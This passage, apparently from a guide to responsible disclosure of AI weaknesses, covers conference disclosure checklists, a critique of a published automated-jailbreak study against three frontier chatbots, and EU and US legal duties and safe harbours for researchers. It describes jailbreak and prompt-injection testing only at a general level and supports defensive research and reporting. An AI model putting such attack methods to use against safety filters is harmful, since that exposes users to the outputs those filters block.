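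| NeurIPS | A checklist on reproducibility, social impact and safeguards for releasing risky models or data | No separate question |
| ACL | A section on limitations and a checklist that asks about potential risks | No separate question |

IEEE S&P had the clearest rule. Authors could submit a paper before telling the vendor, so the notice period could run during review. The organisers also discouraged longer embargoes except in unusual circumstances.

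Authors could complete the whole NeurIPS or ACL checklist without saying whether an affected company knew about the weakness they found. This may help explain why Lent and colleagues found no disclosure statements in the papers they surveyed. One more question would fix this: "If a deployed system failed, whom did you tell, and when?"

### Writing and checking a disclosure statement

A good statement lets a reader reconstruct the decision. It can be a single paragraph, and a reviewer can check most of it in under an hour.

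| What the statement should contain | How a reviewer can check it |
|---|---|
| The systems tested, with versions, dates and access routes | Compare them with the experiments in the paper |
| Whether people rely on those systems | Search for products that name the model |
| Who received a report, when and through which channel | Ask the programme chairs to look at the acknowledgement, so that reviewers don't learn the authors' names |
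| What the recipients replied and whether they fixed the weakness | Check that the authors retested it, and how many times |
| What the authors withheld, why, and who can obtain it | Open the released files and see whether the withheld part is there or easy to rebuild |
| If nobody received a report, the reason | Read the works cited for that reason and see whether they cover the same failure |

Some authors say they told nobody about a weakness because it was already known. Reviewers should ask exactly what was known. The class of attack may be public even if the company doesn't know that its newest model is vulnerable to it. The company can't infer this from the attack being public, since in FAR.AI's results the same public techniques broke two models and failed on two others. The justification is convincing if working inputs against the same version are already public or the company has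 received an equivalent report, but weak if the authors can cite only older papers about other models.

Shevlane and Dafoe would go further. They think researchers shouldn't excuse a risky publication by saying it adds little to the existing literature, or that another group will soon publish the same thing. Instead, researchers should ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" Their argument is persuasive for work that nobody has published yet, since otherwise every group could excuse itself by pointing to the others, but less so when the same working attack is already online, because keeping it out of one more paper protects nobody.

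#### A statement to assess

Owiredu-Ashley, an independent researcher, published *ADVERSA* in March 2026. An automated attacker held 15 conversations of up to ten rounds with Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, and obtained a jailbreak in four (27%). With so few conversations, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to 55%. Owiredu-Ashley acknowledges this uncertainty and advises against treating any of the results as a stable property of a model.

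The paper's disclosure statement is better than most. It names the companies whose systems Owiredu-Ashley tested and reports that none of them was notified. Owiredu-Ashley's reason is that the successful prompts used kinds of pretext already described in earlier papers and exposed no new technical weakness. Owiredu-Ashley withheld the prompts and the descriptions of two of the five harmful goals, but offers the prompts to researchers who want to replicate the study.

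The reason justifies publishing without an embargo, but not telling nobody. Readers learned of no new class of attack, and a delay would have kept little from attackers. However, three of the four jailbreaks succeeded in the first round with the highest possible score from all three automated judges. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI could have used those exact prompts to test and adjust their filters, and they could not have learned from the earlier papers that these particular versions would fail. Sending three emails on the day of publication would have taken a few minutes without delaying the paper.

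Withholding the prompts is also less effective than it looks. Owiredu-Ashley's release includes the retrained attacker model, which can write new prompts of the same kind. Because the successful attacks worked quickly, someone with the necessary hardware might not need many attempts to replace the withheld prompts. Releasing the model may be scientifically justified, since others need it to repeat the experiment, but the statement should weigh that benefit against the risk. It discusses the risk of releasing the framework only in general terms.

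A reviewer should also look closely at the conversation logs before release. They contain every attacker prompt and every answer, so somebody has to remove the prompts. The answers need the same care, because a complete answer to a harmful request can be as useful to a criminal as the prompt that produced it.

The statement would have been convincing if it had said, "We sent the successful prompts to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on the day of publication. We release the attacker model because others cannot repeat the experiment without it, and we tested how easily it reproduces the prompts we withheld."

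## What law and licence terms require

In most countries, the law does not require a finder to report a weakness in an AI model, whether it is a research classifier or a commercial chatbot. Private reports and embargoes are voluntary norms. Legal duties fall mainly on companies that put products on the market, and some strict ones took effect in the European Union in September 2026. Finders must still obey the law and any contract while testing, and both restrict tests on somebody else's service much more than tests on downloaded weights.

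A few countries regulate finders directly. China's 2021 rules on network products forbid publishing a vulnerability before the maker has a fix, unless the finder first consults the maker and the authorities. They also forbid passing unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the maker. Belgium protects good-faith finders from prosecution if they report promptly.

### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

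The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) applies to "products with digital elements", roughly any hardware or software supplied commercially in the EU that can connect to a device or network. Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues (2026) observe in *Get Ready* that companies' disclosure practices were mostly voluntary before the Act. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents to the authorities. This duty covers products already on sale and, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*, continues after a manufacturer stops supporting a product. Most of manufacturers' other duties begin on 11 December 2027.

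A finder's report does not normally start the clock. A vulnerability counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission, and a researcher testing on their own accounts is not a malicious actor. Suppose that the invented email assistant is an app that people install, and that its maker learns of the weakness in December 2026:

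| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 December | The finder's report arrives, and no legal deadline starts |
| 8 December, 9 a.m. | The company's logs show that a thief has used the weakness |
| 9 December, 9 a.m. | An early warning to the authorities is due |
| 11 December, 9 a.m. | A fuller notice is due, including what users can do to protect themselves |
| 15 December | The company has a working filter |
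| 29 December | The final report is due, 14 days after the filter became available |

The company files these reports on a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and they go to ENISA and a national incident-response team. That team can delay passing the details to other countries while coordinated disclosure is under way. But the company must also inform affected users, and if it is slow, the national team may inform them instead. An embargo agreed until mid-January could therefore end in December, which is sensible because the thief already knows about the weakness.

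The reporting duty is weaker for now because, on a literal reading, the Act's fines do not start until December 2027. Only the reporting article and the chapter on testing bodies apply earlier. On the same reading, Article 15 also starts in December 2027. It lets anyone voluntarily report a vulnerability to a national team or ENISA. The recipients must keep the information confidential, and reporting creates no new obligations for the finder, but the article gives no immunity for a crime committed during the test.

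From December 2027, a manufacturer will also need a coordinated disclosure policy and a contact address for reports, so AI companies that sell covered products in the EU will have to open a reporting channel if they don't have one. A manufacturer that identifies a vulnerability in another party's component, even a free one, will have to tell whoever maintains it and share any fix it has written. If model weights count as a component, manufacturers will have to report vulnerabilities they identify in a model to its developer.

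Publishing a measurement may have legal consequences for companies the finder does not know about. New products must reach the market "without known exploitable vulnerabilities", subject to the manufacturer's risk assessment. A published attack on an open model could make a weakness known in every product built on it. The weakness is exploitable if an attacker could use it in practice. A working prompt injection against an assistant with access to people's email would probably qualify, but a lower benchmark score normally would not.

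#### Which AI products it covers

Whether the Cyber Resilience Act covers a chatbot can depend on how people access it. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* explains that, under guidance the European Commission adopted in July 2026, the Act covers software that a user installs but not software that runs remotely and that the user merely accesses. If an installed app needs its maker's own servers to perform one of its functions, the Act covers those servers too. A weakness in a hosted model could therefore fall under the Act because the company offers a phone app, but outside it if the same model were available only through a web page. A larger cloud company may instead have to report incidents under NIS2, the EU's directive on the security of important services.

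Many companies build apps on another company's hosted model. The European Union excludes cloud services designed outside the manufacturer's responsibility, so the Act would usually cover the app but not the model. Using a hosted model doesn't relieve the app's maker of its own duties. The law firm CMS argues in *AI in every product* that a business that builds AI into its product is in much the same legal position whether it uses a commercial API or an open model.

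The Act does not settle whether bare weights count as software. It defines software as computer code, and a file of weights contains numbers that other software has to load. The weights are arguably part of the program, since the program is useless without them. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a summary of the July guidance, notes that the Commission may later explain how the Act and the EU's AI Act fit together.

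#### Open-source models and their stewards

A university that gives away a classifier and earns nothing from it has no duties under the Act, which covers free and open-source software only when somebody supplies it commercially. Charging a price is the most obvious sign of commercial supply, but requiring users to hand over personal data can also count. Donations do not normally count. According to Orrick, neither does offering optional support for a separate fee. A site such as Hugging Face does not become a distributor just by hosting the files.

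The Act has an intermediate category, the open-source software steward. This is an organisation, other than the manufacturer, that gives sustained support to free software intended for commercial use and keeps it viable. A non-profit laboratory that maintains an open model for companies to build on might qualify. Stewards must have a security policy, cooperate with the authorities and report active exploitation to the extent that they take part in development. Authorities can't fine them for any breach. The article on stewards applies from December 2027, and ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* likewise describes the platform as open to stewards "once applicable".

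Under the guidance, a company that sells one version of an open-source program and gives away another has a steward's duties for the free version, but an individual who does the same does not have those duties.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk, and has separate rules for general-purpose models such as large language models. Unlike the Cyber Resilience Act, it applies whether or not a product connects to anything (Taylor Wessing, 2025). It excludes AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. A separate exclusion covers research and testing before a model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. The words "solely" and "before" leave room for dispute about research models that companies later adopt, and the European Commission has said that both exclusions need guidance.

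Open-source AI systems are also exempt unless they are high-risk, do something the Act prohibits, or have to meet its transparency rules, for example because they interact with people. Developers of open general-purpose models have a narrower exemption, which frees them from some documentation duties. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a licence does not qualify if it allows only research or non-commercial use, or if it restricts companies with very many users.

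The exemption disappears for models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training used more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. The guidelines use $10^{23}$ as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose at all. A common estimate of the number of operations is

$$C\approx 6ND,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens in the training run.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Likely position |
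|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B | 6.9 billion | 300 billion | $1.2\times10^{22}$ | Probably not a general-purpose model |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | About 15 trillion | $6.3\times10^{24}$ | General-purpose |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | About 15 trillion | $3.6\times10^{25}$ | Presumed to have systemic risk |

A developer of a model with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay, even if anyone can download the weights. This duty began on 2 August 2025, but developers of models already on the market by that date, including Llama 3.1, have until August 2027 to comply.

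Providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or border control, have a separate duty to report serious incidents. They must report within 15 days of becoming aware of an incident, within 10 days if somebody has died, and within two days if it has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. Serious incidents also include grave harm to health, property or the environment and breaches of fundamental-rights law. All of these are harms that have already happened, so a finding that a hiring system is easy to fool does not by itself trigger the duty.

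The 2026 Digital Omnibus, a law amending the AI Act, postponed the rules on high-risk systems, which had been due to start on 2 August 2026. The law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products that already have their own safety laws. The duty to report incidents is in a different chapter, but it applies only to high-risk systems, so in practice it has little effect until those rules start.

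The same delay affects the clearest legal statement on robustness. The AI Act lists adversarial examples among the "AI specific vulnerabilities" that makers of high-risk systems must address where appropriate. Lawmakers thus sided with those who judge a weakness by its outcome, but only for a small group of deployed systems. A high-risk product will count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements if it meets the security requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act and its maker declares this in the paperwork.

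### Where the law and the practical distinction differ

The two Acts match the division between research models and deployed systems at the extremes. In between, their requirements depend on whether there is commercial activity, where the software runs and its risk category, whereas a finder mainly needs to know who could be harmed.

| Example | Do people rely on it? | Cyber Resilience Act | AI Act duty to report incidents |
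|---|---|---|---|
| A university's free classifier | No known users | Outside | None |
| A research program sold to a few laboratories | Hardly anyone | Probably inside | None, unless it is high-risk |
| A content filter that runs only on a website's servers | Yes | Usually outside | Only if it is high-risk |
| An AI assistant in an installed app | Yes | Inside | Only if it is high-risk |
| A free open-weight model inside many products | Yes | Product makers inside, model developer often outside | On the developer, if the model has systemic risk |

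The website's filter is the most important mismatch between legal duties and users' need for protection. Teenagers may depend on it, yet its operator may have no duty under either Act to accept a finder's report. The finder should still send one, because a legal exemption only limits what the authorities can demand from the operator. It doesn't affect whether a warning would protect users.

### The finder's own legal risk

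Running downloaded weights on one's own computer is legally much safer than testing a hosted service, because laws against hacking generally concern access to somebody else's computer. The finder still has to follow the model's licence and must not create illegal material. On a hosted service, the finder also has to consider hacking laws, the company's terms and the privacy of other users. Reading a stranger's email through a faulty assistant could cause a personal data breach that the company has to report to a data protection authority within 72 hours. This is another reason to test with two accounts of one's own.

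#### Prosecution in the United States

In May 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to bring charges for good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. To qualify, the research must be solely for testing, investigating or correcting a security flaw, and the researcher must try to avoid harm and use the results mainly to make that kind of product or service safer. The department also told prosecutors not to bring charges merely because someone broke a website's terms of service.

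The policy is valuable but narrow. It is an instruction to federal prosecutors that a later administration can withdraw, and it doesn't stop a company from suing or a state from prosecuting. It also refers to security flaws, so it easily covers testing whether an assistant can be made to leak a password but may not cover testing whether a chatbot gives racist advice.

#### The 2024 copyright decision

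US copyright law forbids breaking technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. Every three years the Librarian of Congress grants exemptions on the advice of the Copyright Office. Researchers asked for an exemption to test generative AI for bias and other harmful behaviour, and the Librarian refused it in October 2024. The Office accepted that the research mattered, but concluded that the obstacles researchers described, such as closed accounts and usage limits, came from companies' control over their own platforms and not from the ban on breaking locks.

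The refusal is less damaging than it sounds, because on the same reasoning an ordinary conversation that gets a chatbot to break its rules is unlikely to count as breaking a digital lock, though no general ruling establishes this. The Librarian also renewed the existing exemption for good-faith security research, which matters more for extracting an encrypted model from a phone the researcher owns than for prompting a chatbot.

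#### Terms of service and licences

For most researchers, the most likely penalty is losing an account. OpenAI's 2024 terms of use, for example, forbade users from bypassing its safety measures, which jailbreak tests do. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, argue that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban independent researchers who expose flaws. Reid Southen, a film artist, said that the image-generation company Midjourney banned him after he showed that its model reproduced scenes from films. A few such cases aren't enough to estimate how much research the threat prevents, but a researcher whose project depends on one account has reason to be careful.

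Licences for downloaded models can contain similar limits. Common open-source licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 let anyone test a model and publish the results. But Meta's acceptable-use policy for Llama 3.2 prohibits deliberately circumventing safety measures, so someone who jailbreaks the model on their own computer may be breaking its terms. Meta would probably find such tests difficult to detect until the results were published.

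Some software licences forbid users to publish benchmark results. People call this a DeWitt clause, after David DeWitt, a database researcher whose unflattering tests of Oracle's software led the company to adopt one. The clause binds anyone who accepts the licence, and MLCommons leaves out open-weight models whose licences contain one. The Cyber Resilience Act counts software as free and open-source only if its licence grants all the rights needed to use, modify and share it freely, so a developer that bans publishing measurements could lose the Act's open-source exemption as well as its reputation.

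#### Safe harbours

A safe harbour can remove much of this risk if it covers the test the finder wants to run, but many cover only security testing. IBM (2025), for instance, protects good-faith testing of "a security flaw or vulnerability", wording close to the Justice Department's. Such a policy would protect someone who reports a data leak, but perhaps not someone who measures how often a model gives dangerous medical advice.

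HackerOne offers companies two safe harbor templates, one for security research and one for AI research. The older *Safe Harbor*, for security, excludes research done for extortion and advises researchers to ask before doing anything borderline. HackerOne added the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor in January 2026 (HackerOne, 2026). An organisation that adopts it treats good-faith tests of its own AI systems as authorised, promises not to sue, and waives terms of service that would forbid them. It doesn't protect researchers who test a company that hasn't adopted it. CyberScoop reports that the AI template extends to AI safety and to research on unintended behaviour.

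The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) goes further for a smaller group. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to give some independent evaluators free access to models with systemic risk, and not to retaliate legally or technically against them for testing the models or publishing the results. The evaluators must avoid harm and follow the company's disclosure procedure. The company can't delay publication by more than 30 business days, about six weeks, unless publication would materially increase the risk. This limit is close to CERT/CC's 45 days, and much better for researchers than the open-ended confidentiality agreements in some bounty programmes. The code would be fairer still if it covered anyone who tests responsibly, not only evaluators the company has accepted.

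Before testing a hosted model, a finder should save a copy of the safe harbour and check whether it protects the finder's account as well as ruling out a lawsuit. If the safe harbour doesn't mention AI safety, the finder can ask for permission in writing, describing the planned test. A promise from the company that deploys a model may not bind the company that developed it.

### International standards

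Two voluntary standards describe good practice for companies. ISO/IEC 29147 covers what outsiders see, including how a company receives reports and publishes warnings. ISO/IEC 30111 covers the work inside the company, from confirming a report to releasing a fix. Neither sets a universal publication deadline or places a duty on the finder. They bind a company only through a contract or a law that relies on them.

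Both were written for software in general. ETSI, a European standards body, has since produced EN 304 223, a baseline security standard for AI models and systems developed from a British code of practice. Under the standard, developers and organisations that run AI systems should publish a clear vulnerability disclosure policy. The British code is not intended for academics who build and test AI only for research and will never deploy it. This is closer than either EU Act comes to the distinction a finder has to make between research models and deployed systems, but it depends on what the academics intend, and they may not know who has deployed their model.

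### Duties and deadlines in December 2026

| Duty | Who bears it | What triggers it | Deadline | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report an actively exploited vulnerability | Manufacturer under the Cyber Resilience Act | Learning of reliable evidence that an attacker has used it | 24 hours, then 72 hours; final report 14 days after a fix or workaround is available | Yes |
| Report a severe security incident | The same manufacturer | Learning of the incident | 24 hours, then 72 hours; final report a month after the 72-hour notice | Yes |
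| Inform affected users | The same manufacturer | Either event above | No fixed number of days | Yes |
| Have a disclosure policy and a contact address | The same manufacturer | Placing a covered product on the EU market | Before sale and throughout the support period | From 11 December 2027 |
| Tell the maintainer of a faulty component | The same manufacturer | Identifying a vulnerability in it | No fixed number of days | From 11 December 2027 |
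| Keep a security policy and report active exploitation | Open-source steward | Supporting free software meant for commercial use | 24 and 72 hours for reports, as far as the steward takes part in development | From 11 December 2027 |
| Report a serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | Model developer under the AI Act | Learning of the incident | Without undue delay | Yes, but from August 2027 for models on the market before August 2025 |
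| Report a serious incident involving a high-risk system | Provider under the AI Act | Learning of the incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | In practice from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Report a personal data breach | Organisation responsible for the data under EU privacy law | Learning of a breach that is likely to put people at risk | 72 hours | Yes |
| Obey a licence, service terms or confidentiality agreement | Finder who accepted it | Testing or publishing | As long as the agreement lasts | Yes |
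| Report privately before publishing | Finder | Finding a weakness in a deployed system | Usually 45 to 90 days before publication | A norm, not a general legal duty in the EU or the US |
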